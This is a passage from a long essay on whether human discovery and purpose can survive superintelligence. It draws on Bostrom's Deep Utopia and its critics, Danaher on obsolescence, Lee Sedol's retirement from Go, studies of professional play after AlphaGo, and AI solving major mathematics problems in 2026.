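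Leisure is at risk because many hobbies are partly useful, and technology can provide the same benefits without the hobby. Suppose a woman runs to stay fit and improve her mood. In Hammerton's summary of the book, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept. A change to her brain could improve her mood. She would still have a reason to run if she enjoyed it, but people who exercise only because it is good for them would no longer have a reason to.

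People now have to do their own learning, but Bostrom says a superintelligence could add knowledge by editing the brain directly. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he explains that the machine would have to read the current state of perhaps trillions of synapses, the connections between brain cells, and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out which changes would add the new knowledge without damaging the old or altering the person too much, and make all those changes. He thinks this would take a mature superintelligence, and that until one exists people will have to keep reading, thinking and talking.

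If the editing worked, it would do more than any tutor could. Alison Hills argued that the abilities involved in understanding come from practice, but a machine that could rewrite a brain might supply them without it. The mathematician could go to bed puzzled by a proof and wake up able to explain it, adapt it and find its weak points. She would then understand it as well as if she had discovered it, and would lack only the discovery itself.

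These losses wouldn't all happen at once. Machines could know the answers long before anyone could put them directly into people's brains. Until then, people would still have to work to understand those answers, as mathematicians do in 2026.

Child-rearing is the hardest case because it affects someone else's welfare. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, a review by Ginevra Davis, describes an AI nanny that is perfectly responsive and even has the right flaws. If the nanny would raise the child better, parents who did it themselves, which Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting", would be doing the child some harm. A scientist who insists on finding a cure herself while patients wait does similar harm.

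But Bostrom thinks parenting may survive better than most activities. Even if a robot could replace a parent without anyone noticing, he told Bi, something of value might be lost, because the child would no longer have a relationship with that person. A theorem has no such relationship with the mathematician who proves it, so replacing the mathematician takes nothing away from the theorem.

### Five defences against pointlessness

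Bostrom offers what The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against futility. Each adds to the one before, and they have very different implications for discovery.

Bostrom begins with pleasure, or "hedonic valence". He told Clearer Thinking that it may be the most important single thing a utopia could offer, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could sample what would be available. In his review of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander imagines pleasure replacing discovery, with a resident who walks through the woods at sunrise feeling the excitement Einstein felt at the first glimmers of relativity. Unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, she would know that she had discovered nothing.

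Bostrom's next answer is "experience texture", which means that the pleasure is about something. People could enjoy contemplating beauty, goodness or a deep truth, with minds far better equipped for it than ours. Alexander points out that this includes the truths of science, which the residents could still try to understand, though nobody would ask for their help in finding them. A mathematician who cared more about seeing why a theorem is true than about proving it might be better off than she is now.

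The third defence is "autotelic activity", or activity worth doing for its own sake. If working on a hard problem is good in itself, it is still worth doing when a machine has the answer, so rediscovery keeps its value. But people need something to aim at in any activity, and most of the old aims have gone.

Bostrom therefore adds "artificial purpose", which people create by setting themselves goals and limiting how they may reach them, as Suits's players do. Artificial purpose keeps as much of discovery as Seeker's game does, but Bostrom concedes that some people will find such purposes fake.

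Bostrom's last defence, "sociocultural entanglement", is meant to supply real purposes. Suppose Anna cares about Ben and wants him to have what he wants, and Ben wants her to do a certain thing herself. Anna now has a goal that no machine can reach for her. Bostrom admits the bare example is a bit hokey, but he thinks subtler versions are common. The interviewer suggests a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple asked a friend to do it and would be disappointed to learn that the friend hadn't bothered. Traditions can work the same way, because a family that sent robots to perform its rituals would not have kept them up.

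This is the only one of the five that could make human discovery needed again. If a teacher hoped for thirty years that her student would prove a certain conjecture, only the student could fulfil that hope. A community of mathematicians could also regard proving things by hand as a tradition to continue. But they would need the student to find the proof and would have no need of the proof itself. Most mathematicians today would be baffled by a colleague who wanted a particular person to prove a theorem and didn't care whether it was true. People started research traditions to find things out, so continuing them after machines had found everything would make them more like ceremonies.

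Bostrom thinks people would come to care more about reasons of this kind. He compares them to stars, which the sun hides in the daytime. Illness, poverty and injustice are so urgent now that we barely notice what he calls "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He suggests that the beauty of an action often depends on who did it, why and how. If that is right, a proof that a person worked out by hand could be worth having for the same reason as a handmade gift.

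### Could the discoveries run out anyway?

Bostrom isn't sure that mathematicians would have plenty of problems left if machines hadn't solved them, as mathematicians who blame the machines assume. He discusses this under the heading of "interestingness", which he suggests people may value because their ancestors survived by seeking out new information and challenges.

One way to run out of discoveries is personal, and it doesn't depend on machines. Someone who lived for a thousand years might exhaust most of what Shakespeare could show her in a few decades of study. Bostrom thinks this happens even in a normal life. He tells his fictional students that his lectures will probably interest them less than the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A baby learns that objects persist and that other people have minds, and no adult learns such important things so quickly.

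Bostrom suggests that residents who had exhausted the available art could change their standards a little so that finer differences interested them. They could also rely more on pleasures that don't wear out. A cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be as good as one a century earlier, but a profound truth can strike her for the first time only once. Neither answer does much to preserve discovery, because pleasures like tea don't replace it and people who learned to be fascinated by ever smaller differences would make ever smaller discoveries.

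A whole civilisation could run out of important discoveries too. Bostrom guesses that the objective interestingness of events will peak around the arrival of superintelligence, stay extremely high for perhaps a decade, and then fall below its level in even the stagnant periods of history, because people or machines may already have made the most important discoveries. He told Clearer Thinking that humanity could in principle reach almost the same position without advanced AI, by writing separate software for each task over a very long time. If there are only so many basic laws of nature, humans would eventually have found them all without machines making the discoveries.

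Discoveries might never run out, because new ideas combine earlier ones and the number of possible combinations grows without limit. That seems true of mathematics, where there is no last theorem, but nobody knows whether the number of theorems that matter to anybody is also unlimited. Bostrom allows for an endless supply of lesser discoveries. He also suggests that people could study patterns that keep changing, such as fashions or ecosystems, instead of timeless laws. That would keep the material from running out, but he admits that machines would still understand the new patterns long before people did.

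Even if important discoveries are bound to run out, people lose something when machines make them first. If machines made all the remaining ones in a decade, people would make almost none, whereas another thousand years of human research would give a great many people something important to find.

Bostrom has suggested that people could slow the process down. If they lived for many centuries, he told Bi, they might not want to learn every answer immediately, because "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity". They could save a mystery for a special occasion, like a bottle of champagne from a rare year. Yudkowsky has made related proposals for keeping some answers hidden. A person can save a mystery alone if nobody tells her the answer, but most famous problems are shared, and one person who asked a machine and told her friends could spoil the answer for everyone.

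In his teens, Bostrom decided that philosophy had a deadline, because AIs or cognitively enhanced humans would one day do it much better. He has since worked on questions whose answers might be useful soon. This has meant giving up some of the pleasure of discovery, since he admits to being curious about the eternal questions he left alone.

### What the reviewers doubted

Hammerton enjoyed the book but wanted firmer conclusions. Bostrom suggests that a life of intense beauty, pleasure and engaging challenges could make up for a shortage of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom can't show this without explaining how to weigh one kind of value against another, which he doesn't do. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about losing discovery. In his essay on ChatGPT, Lederman also thought that a future where human work isn't needed could be much better overall, but he too had to assume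 that the gains would outweigh the loss.

Hammerton's other main complaint concerns meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which redundant people couldn't do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good isn't enough, and builds a theory on which it can be. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but says that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. For the mathematician, the question is whether admiring a proof could ever mean as much as contributing a new one, and anyone who already thinks it couldn't will find little in the book to change her mind.

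A few months before this review appeared, Bostrom told Clearer Thinking he hoped the book would put people in an open-minded and generous mood if they ever had to decide what the future should be like. He said it wasn't arguing for a thesis or trying to sell a utopia. That is a fair reason to leave a question open, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the compensation would be enough.

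Alexander goes through the book's answers under increasingly strict rules against cheating. People who only want to avoid empty bliss can appreciate art, and those who want a risk of failure can play sport. He starts to find the solutions "gimmicky" when people want to make a difference. For example, one person could promise to be sad unless another climbed Everest. The climb would then save somebody from sadness, but the sadness would exist only to give the climber something to do. A teacher who hopes for years that a student will prove a theorem is a less contrived case, unless the teacher adopted the hope as a favour.

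He also doubts that games would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and routine exactly how much she would lift in two years, the contest would be dull. The same could happen to research done as a game. A machine that understood the mathematician's brain well enough might be able to predict whether she would ever find the proof, and roughly when. She could decline to ask, but then she would have to avoid learning the prediction as well as the proof.

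Alexander's favorite idea in the book gets only a few sentences. Bostrom mentions places where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. Alexander extends this to people who want to forget something they regret learning, such as whether God exists. In Suits's Utopia, Seeker can solve each problem only once, but in a plastic world he could have his memory of a proof erased and start again. He might then reasonably wonder whether he had already proved the theorem several times.

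Davis objects that people with such powers wouldn't stay human for long, and that Bostrom hardly considers how other kinds of minds would live. Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, instead assumes that if we survive and remain human, we won't be all that different. The assumption matters because a mathematician who could change her own mind might improve it until she could make discoveries again, although she would be competing with machines that were improving too. Or she could remove her wish to discover anything. A desire theorist would have to say that this left her no worse off, which Bostrom's critics could treat as a reason to reject the desire theory.

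The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that the world would ever be solved. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that if any advanced AI system can copy itself and pass on its traits, its descendants will multiply and compete. Energy is finite even for a civilisation that expands at nearly the speed of light. A person who wanted to turn a mountain into candy might find that ten thousand superintelligences wanted to use it for something else. He concludes that there would always be something difficult and important to strive for.

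He may well be right about the competition, but the yacht example suggests why it wouldn't help the mathematician. Superintelligences competing for energy would have plenty of important problems to solve but no reason to ask her to solve them, so the world could be post-instrumental for her even while it remained unsolved for them.

### Danaher on becoming obsolete

John Danaher, who recommended a life of games, thinks people can never become completely obsolete. In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, he defines obsolescence as no longer being useful or used, measured against some goal or standard. People can become obsolete even if their abilities haven't declined. Before electronic computers, scientists and armies employed people who were good at arithmetic. Those people could add just as well afterwards, but the machines had raised the standard.

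He classifies obsolescence in two ways. It can be actual, when a person can't meet the standard, or perceived, when she or others only believe she can't. It can also be narrow, affecting a few skills, or general, affecting nearly all of them. Combining these gives four forms. Automation has often caused actual-narrow obsolescence, as with the human computers. Perceived-narrow obsolescence happens when people wrongly dismiss an older worker's skills. Perceived-general obsolescence is common, since many societies treat the old as having nothing to contribute.

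The remaining form, actual-general obsolescence, would mean that people really were useless for almost everything. The paper's abstract calls this incoherent because people keep inventing new purposes, so machines have no fixed list to work through. Also, the value of some activities, such as chess and friendship, is mainly in taking part, so a better machine doesn't make them pointless.

In the body of the paper, Danaher is more cautious and marks this form as "uncertain". He notes that a terrible injury can take away nearly all of a person's abilities. Institutions built around work might also fail to adapt, leaving some people with nothing to do in practice. Even people who do something for its own sake may suffer if others become much better at it.

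Danaher discussed the paper with a seminar in October 2020, when it was natural to imagine machines taking over one skill at a time. A displaced worker could then look for a skill that machines lacked. General-purpose AI has made this reply much weaker. Burke (2026) reported in *What if Everything Goes Right?* that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that mathematicians were in crisis. If one kind of system can do mathematics, write software and learn other tasks, it may also outperform people at any new purpose they invent.

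The argument from chess has lasted better. Burke writes that people still play widely, although top professionals must now study the machines' moves. But this argument was never about usefulness. Danaher says that humans are, strictly speaking, already obsolete at chess, and a few lines later that the idea of obsolescence makes no sense when applied to games. Both can be true only if he uses the word in two senses. Nobody needs a human to find the best move, but people still have good reason to play. Someone could be unneeded for every activity and still have good reason to do all of them, which is more or less the post-instrumental world that Bostrom describes.

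Danaher gives a good reason to think that people would still have worthwhile things to do, but not that they would still be needed. Research has always been worth doing both for its own sake and because people were needed to do it. He recommends building a "culture of obsolescence", in which people value activities more for their own sake and less for what they contribute, and he thinks many would find this a relief from the pressure to be useful.

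His hardest case is Albert, who wants to be a surgeon from his early teens and trains for twenty years, but is outperformed by a robot just as he finishes. Danaher agrees that this is bad for Albert, but suggests that Albert might have chosen differently if his society hadn't taught him that a career was the main route to happiness. Changing what society teaches could spare the next generation, but it wouldn't help Albert or a mathematician who has spent ten years on a conjecture.

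Danaher thinks people who are already displaced have one consolation, that losing to a machine hurts less than losing to another person. Similarly, workers may feel more solidarity when a whole factory closes than when managers dismiss only the slower half. Scott might have minded less if a robot, rather than Amundsen, had reached the Pole before him.

Albert's story also raises the question of what people owe one another, which Bostrom mostly leaves aside. If the hospital had promised Albert a post, it might owe him something when it bought the robot, however good a life he went on to have. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that he deliberately set aside the problems of governing AI to ask what people should do once those problems had been solved. He therefore writes mostly about how the residents of a solved world might live well. But if some of them wanted to save a mystery for another century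 and others wanted the answer now, they would need to know whether anyone had a right to have it left unsolved.

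## Go and chess after machines overtook the best players

Nobody has lived in a world where superintelligence already knows the answers, but chess and Go players have spent years with machines that can beat the best of them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Those who expect humans to keep doing science after superintelligence often point out that people kept playing chess after Deep Blue. But Lee gave up professional Go, and he has explained why.

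### Lee Sedol and the answer key

According to CNN (2019), Lee's single win was the only time anyone had beaten AlphaGo in competition, though Lee thought a bug in the program probably explained it. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as saying in 2016, after his loss, that AlphaGo had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones, and realise that he had to study more.

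Three years later, Lee Sedol retired at 36 with 18 international and 32 domestic titles, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He said that although frantic effort might make him number one, he still wouldn't be at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the New York Times that people used to be in awe of originality, but that much of that had disappeared since AI arrived. He had stopped enjoying the game, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*.

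Lee gave his fullest account in August 2026, in an interview with the Korean journalist 연 (2026), *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*. He had learned Go as an art, which he thinks shouldn't have right answers, and then found himself studying from what amounted to an answer key. He had expected to advance the game's technique, or to point out its general direction, and to inspire people by doing so. Once he had to follow the machines, he couldn't lead anyone, and this, much more than being beaten, made his profession lose its meaning for him. He jokes that he was the first person to lose his job to AI. He would still play AlphaGo again, because he considers it an honour to have been the first to face it. His only regret is that he prepared so little.

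One man's retirement is limited evidence. Karlan notes that Lee may also have had political reasons for leaving Korean Go, and people's accounts of why they left a job can change over seven years. But in the 2026 interview Lee describes a more specific loss than in the 2019 remark that philosophers have mostly discussed.

### Three readings of the lament

Karlan asks what loss the 2019 remark could refer to. The most natural reading is that no human can ever again be the greatest Go player of all time. Karlan accepts that being the greatest has some value but thinks the value is small. If the universe contained only five Go players, all of them bad, the best would hold the title, but it would have almost no value. If two brilliant players played each other repeatedly and one always won narrowly, nearly all the value would lie in the games they played.

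Karlan also doubts that AlphaGo belongs in the same ranking as human players. Go isn't difficult for it, and it probably has no beliefs or reasons to act on, so it may not be achieving anything when it wins. A fighter jet is faster than any sprinter, but that doesn't diminish the fastest human's achievement. The argument about beliefs might not apply to a superintelligence, since Karlan allows that an AI could in principle be an agent. But a perfectionist values reasoning because it is central to human life, and it would still be central if we met aliens who reasoned just as we do.

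On the second reading, AI makes achievements too easy. If anyone could memorise from a program what took Lee decades to learn, playing at his level would no longer be much of a feat. This worries people who think difficulty gives achievements their value. Karlan replies that players wouldn't stop at Lee's level. Standards in gymnastics have risen so far since the 1940s that the best vaults of that time now look modest, but competing is still hard. As long as people are well short of the limits of human ability, better training raises the standard.

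This reply works especially well for games because the opponent is another person, who can train with the same program. But a mathematician's conjecture doesn't get harder when her tools improve, so she has to find a harder one, which a superintelligence may also have solved.

Karlan accepts the third reading, that AI could displace people from the activities in which they used to achieve things. In Go the displacement would be mainly psychological, with players giving up as Lee did, whatever philosophers told them. In science, even people who hadn't lost heart could be displaced. If a neural network made every significant discovery in a field, the scientists might spend their time maintaining the network, which takes skill, but the discoveries wouldn't be theirs. Karlan also describes a possible science in which networks make precise predictions from patterns in hundreds of dimensions, which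 no human theorist can perceive.

Lee's later account fits this third reading better than the other two, even though he could have gone on playing. Top professionals used to both compete and work out how the game ought to be played. AlphaGo did not end competition between humans, but it took over much of the work of figuring out how to play, which is the part of Go most like research.

### What professionals learned

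Shin and colleagues studied how professionals' play changed, using more than 5.8 million moves made between 1950 and 2021 and taking only the first 60 moves of each game. They scored the moves with KataGo, another program far stronger than any human. In each position KataGo chose the best move, then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player made. The score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move with a 52 per cent chance of winning when the best offered 55 would score 97.

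After allowing for differences between players, the scores were nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points on average, which is small per move, but each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves. Shin and colleagues cite another study of professional Go, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), as confirming the improvement.

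The study also measured originality by finding the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in the record. These novel moves should come later as the record grows, because players have already tried more of the early sequences, but after 2016 they began to come earlier. They also improved, from about 0.6 points worse on average than familiar moves before AlphaGo to less than 0.1 points worse afterwards.

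Shin and colleagues tested whether players were simply memorising, as Lee's phrase about an answer key suggests. The improvement remained when they excluded the moves that matched KataGo's choice, which were about 40 per cent of the total. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also replied better when an opponent first strayed from the machine's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

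The researchers say they haven't established that AI caused the novelty or that the novelty caused the improvement. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation for such a sudden rise after six decades of little change.

It is less clear whether the new moves are original in the sense Lee cared about. A move counts as novel if no professional had played that sequence before, but the player might have seen an AI play it the previous evening. To check, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games the AI played against itself, treating them as if they had been played just before AlphaGo appeared, and the trend hardly changed. That is a good test, but players could have seen far more AI games than that in private.

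KataGo was also the standard for move quality, so a professional who found a sound idea that KataGo rated too low would lose points. This probably happens too rarely to affect the results. Professionals seem to understand Go better than they did in 2015, and they experiment more, but those who wanted to lead the game now depend on a machine for the final judgment of their experiments.

### Two extra stones

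In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a handicap. He started each game with two stones already on the board, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) estimates was worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Because of these conditions, the result did not reverse that of 2016, although PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, makes it sound that way.

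Given a two-stone head start against AI, Shin Jin-seo lost the first game badly, then won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points, mostly by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. His estimated chance of winning was 99 per cent at the start of the deciding game, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), but such estimates generally assume that both sides will play at the machine's level, which no human can. Before the match, people in the Go world had thought that even one win would be a success. In 김's *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”* (2026), Shin says that he didn't beat AI but is sure he narrowed the gap.

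The result supports Karlan's view that human players weren't near their ceiling. It also shows how flexible games are. Suits's players make a task harder so that it is worth doing. By contrast, the two-stone handicap made an impossible task easier, until it was about as hard as the best human could manage. A mathematician can't get a similar handicap on a conjecture. The closest equivalent is a hint, which may give away the idea she wanted to find.

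### Who can train with the machine

Karlan thinks AI leaves the value of human achievement mostly intact, but the paper ends with a worry about justice. Becoming excellent takes money and time. If the best AI training is expensive, wealthier people will pull ahead, and two people who try equally hard will end up like Hirji's brother and sister poets. Karlan compares this to motorsport, where young drivers need huge investment to have any chance. The danger is greatest in fields where AI training helps a lot and success means doing better than others, as in Go and in science, where people compete for doctoral places and jobs.

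Chess looks like an exception, because anyone with an internet connection can study with an engine on a chess website. Karlan doubted that the same would happen in Go and would have been "very surprised" to see free programs as powerful as AlphaGo in the near future. But KataGo is free to download and strong enough that researchers use it as their standard of good play. The price of the program has not been the main barrier in Go.

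The gap in skill between players may still have grown. In a July 2026 lecture, Lee said that AI hadn't levelled out players' skill, because the top players use it better and have pulled further ahead (서울신문, *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해*, 2026). By September he was comparing the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between heaven and earth (장, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, 2026). He also said that Go shows how quickly people's abilities rise as they learn from AI.

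If this one expert's impressions are right, the gap comes mostly from how well players study. That is harder to call unjust than a gap that comes from money, though study and money can be hard to separate when some players can afford to study all day. Karlan's original worry applies better to mathematics in 2026, when companies had stronger models than the ones they let mathematicians use.

### Why chess stayed popular

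Chess has had longer to adjust. Karlan reports that, judging by registrations on the largest chess website, the game reached its highest popularity yet in 2020, more than twenty years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Grandmasters still compete for large prizes. Players learned new openings from engines, which led to more complicated styles of play. Faster forms of the game became more popular as classical games between top players produced too many draws. Machine learning can also help people judge proposed rule changes, which can make a stale game interesting again.

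Registrations are a rough measure, because many people open an account and play twice, and lockdowns in 2020 kept a lot of people at home with little to do. The figures do show that the game has survived unbeatable machines. They are much weaker evidence of whether the best players enjoy it as much as they did, or of how it feels to prepare an opening that an engine has already analysed.

They also mostly concern people who were never going to be the best. An amateur already knew that thousands of people played better than she did, so a machine that also does changes very little for her. Lee was one of a handful of people whose games helped shape how everyone else played. Researchers have more in common with him than with the amateur, because even a modest paper is supposed to contain something that nobody knew before.

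Chess tournaments ban engines, but a phone can now run a program that would beat the world champion, so organisers have to search players and look for games that match an engine's choices too closely. The ban is easy to justify because a tournament is meant to show which person plays best, and the result no longer shows that if a player consults an engine.

### Where the comparison with research fails

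Banning engines from a chess tournament harms nobody outside it, but a medical journal that refused to print cures found by machines would keep those cures from patients. Research can exclude machines without harming anyone only when nobody needs the results, and people have usually paid for research because they needed the results.

In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, the software developer Fernando Borretti (2026) calls the chess analogy the one interesting consolation among otherwise bad ones, most of which assume that people will still choose the problems, teach the results or organise them. His main objection to the analogy is that chess is self-contained, since its results don't help anyone understand planetary orbits or how a drug binds to a protein. Few people want to watch two computers play each other, so computers don't compete with human players for an audience. But a machine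 that proves theorems faster and more cheaply than people competes with mathematicians, because it is useful to science and engineering.

Karlan's example of protein folding shows how this could happen. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the sequence used to take great skill. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, can now do it accurately. Learning to do it by hand might still be a valuable achievement, for the same reason playing Go is. But molecular biology departments pay experts because their skills are useful to biology. Once a program meets that need, predicting shapes by hand becomes a game, and departments are unlikely to pay anyone to do it.

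Karlan's story simplifies the history, because biologists got most of their reliable structures from experiments and still run them. Lee lost both the point of his work and his living, but a biologist in the story could lose only her living. She could still find a point in the work if she enjoys the puzzle for its own sake, though her department would no longer have a reason to pay her. Chess professionals avoid this because their sponsors were always paying for a contest between people.

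Some research is closer to chess than Borretti allows. Many theorems in pure mathematics have no known use, and for those the argument about cheaper machines has less force. A university that pays for such work because it wants people to understand mathematics still has a reason to employ mathematicians. But mathematics differs from chess and Go in that a new theorem may rest on hundreds of earlier ones. Borretti expects that people could be students of machine mathematics only until its frontier was too far away for anyone to reach in a lifetime, however narrowly they specialised. Go players don't face this limit, because every game begins on an empty board and a beginner in 2026 needs no more preparation to start playing than one in 1950.

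That leaves people who would do mathematics unpaid, for pleasure. Borretti once planned to do the same with programming, letting AI write the code at work and writing his own at home. He still writes his own, but the people around him, who used to discuss type systems and compilers, now discuss how to manage AI agents. Hand-made projects attract careless machine-written contributions. He wonders whether anyone would use a new programming language he designed. He concludes that very few people can keep up an activity for long purely for its own sake, because they also care about status and being useful.

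This is partly a prediction, and Borretti admits that, for simplicity, he states his predictions more firmly than the evidence allows. Mountaineers and amateur musicians continue for decades without being useful to anyone. But they usually have clubs, partners or an audience, and chess players also have opponents and ratings, all of which require people to take part. A mathematician's community is largely made up of readers who want to learn something from her, which is closer to what Lee wanted from other Go players. In 2026 those readers began getting many of their theorems from machines.

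## Mathematics in 2026, when AI began solving the famous problems

Between 2015 and 2025, people solved about three famous open problems in mathematics a year, and none of the solvers reported using AI. By the end of November 2026, the total for 2026 had reached 13, and AI had a part in every solution. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) bases these figures on Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems. Over about six months, mathematicians went through something similar to what Go players experienced in a single week in March 2016, when they met a machine they couldn't beat.

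### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

In mid-May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs in a finite set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. For 80 years mathematicians had expected him to be right.

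On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain polynomial maps always have a polynomial inverse. The counterexample was short enough for a social media post. Four days later Terence Tao said in his lecture to the congress in Philadelphia that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", as Howlett reports.

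OpenAI followed on 1 August with ten results that solved or made progress on open problems, each costing roughly $2,000 in computing. Collas points out that the company didn't say how many problems it had tried, so the figure leaves out what it spent on failures.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that they can, producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026) reports that the work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, and *What should we tell our students?* (Lozano-Robledo, 2026) puts the computing cost at about $15 million. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, proved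 the stronger result that the equations can break down without any outside force.

The 372 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October took far less computing, with each result needing an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, according to Leech and colleagues. By OpenAI's account, 63 per cent of the papers solved their problem completely and another 27 per cent settled special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the papers. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

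On 20 November Alpöge posted four pages on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Hardly anyone had doubted it. Computers had checked the first 12 trillion cases, and mathematicians had spent a century proving theorems that assumed it was true. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which no human has read. Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages.

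The next day the community that maintains Lean said it had full confidence in the proof and congratulated Alpöge "on this achievement", according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Gwen Bradford holds that achieving something requires the right sort of understanding of the product. Nobody has that understanding of this proof. But Alpöge did much more than type a question. Pagel explains that the human in such projects frames the question and steers, and that Alpöge describes repeated attempts. Getting a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis was probably very difficult, and Alpöge may well have achieved that, but that is different from proving it himself.

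*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2 December 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for one year was four.

The count also weakens the popular explanation that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted most AI results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and Collas thought that searching for counterexamples suited machines best. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The count is limited, because the number of papers that mention a problem measures its fame, and people may learn more from an obscure problem than from a famous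 one.

### How mathematicians reacted

Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley, came to hear the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up called Axiom Math. He told them that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. "You need to brace," he said. According to Quanta Magazine, the audience was so angry that he couldn't get through a slide without a new wave of questions. When he said that mathematicians would do their "very best" to avoid the future the students feared, one of them, hands trembling, asked what his very best was. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the exchange on Mastodon and wanted to know how Ono had answered, but the article doesn't report it.

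Scott Aaronson wrote that month that humans were "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems. After the October release, his nine-year-old son told his mother, Moshkovitz, that a robot had "cooked" her. Aaronson thinks it helps that everyone who cared about solving clearly stated problems is now in the same position. Danaher had earlier made a similar point, suggesting that workers feel more solidarity if a whole factory closes.

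Teachers heard from students who weren't sure whether to begin. In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Ranade (2026) recalls one who came to office hours at Berkeley the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement and said, "I really need some therapy." In late October, another said they used to be really motivated but didn't feel like making any effort now that the models could do everything with a prompt. Ranade is fairly sure that mathematics will survive, but less sure about ordinary mathematicians. Society has to train many tens of thousands of mathematicians to find the few great ones, just as it takes a generation of children excited about basketball to produce one Steph Curry.

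In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, asked its president to declare an AI "emergency". The society held a conference in late October, which filled a lecture hall and drew more than 750 online viewers. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, wonders whether this was the response the 42 had in mind. Ben Green, the Oxford mathematician who convened the conference with Jon Keating, said in his opening remarks that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat" (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, 2026).

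Some mathematicians were more hopeful. On 5 October Jeremy Avigad, who works on logic and computer proof, published *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026). He advises colleagues to attempt harder problems, because AI had so far solved open problems "by cobbling together available techniques". The next day OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Moshkovitz judged one of the proof's constructions to be completely new and bizarre, which weakened this part of Avigad's case.

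Avigad's other argument has held up better. Mathematicians choose their own questions, grade the solutions and keep the ones they like best. When Bernhard Riemann rethought the foundations of geometry for a lecture in the 1850s, he wasn't solving an established problem, and his ideas became central to Einstein's theory of gravity decades later. Avigad credits a colleague with observing that no method of training a model by rewarding success could have captured the value of Riemann's choices, because the benefits were so diffuse and took so long to appear. Ranade doubts that this will protect mathematicians for long, and expects companies to build benchmarks for asking good questions and train their models on those too.

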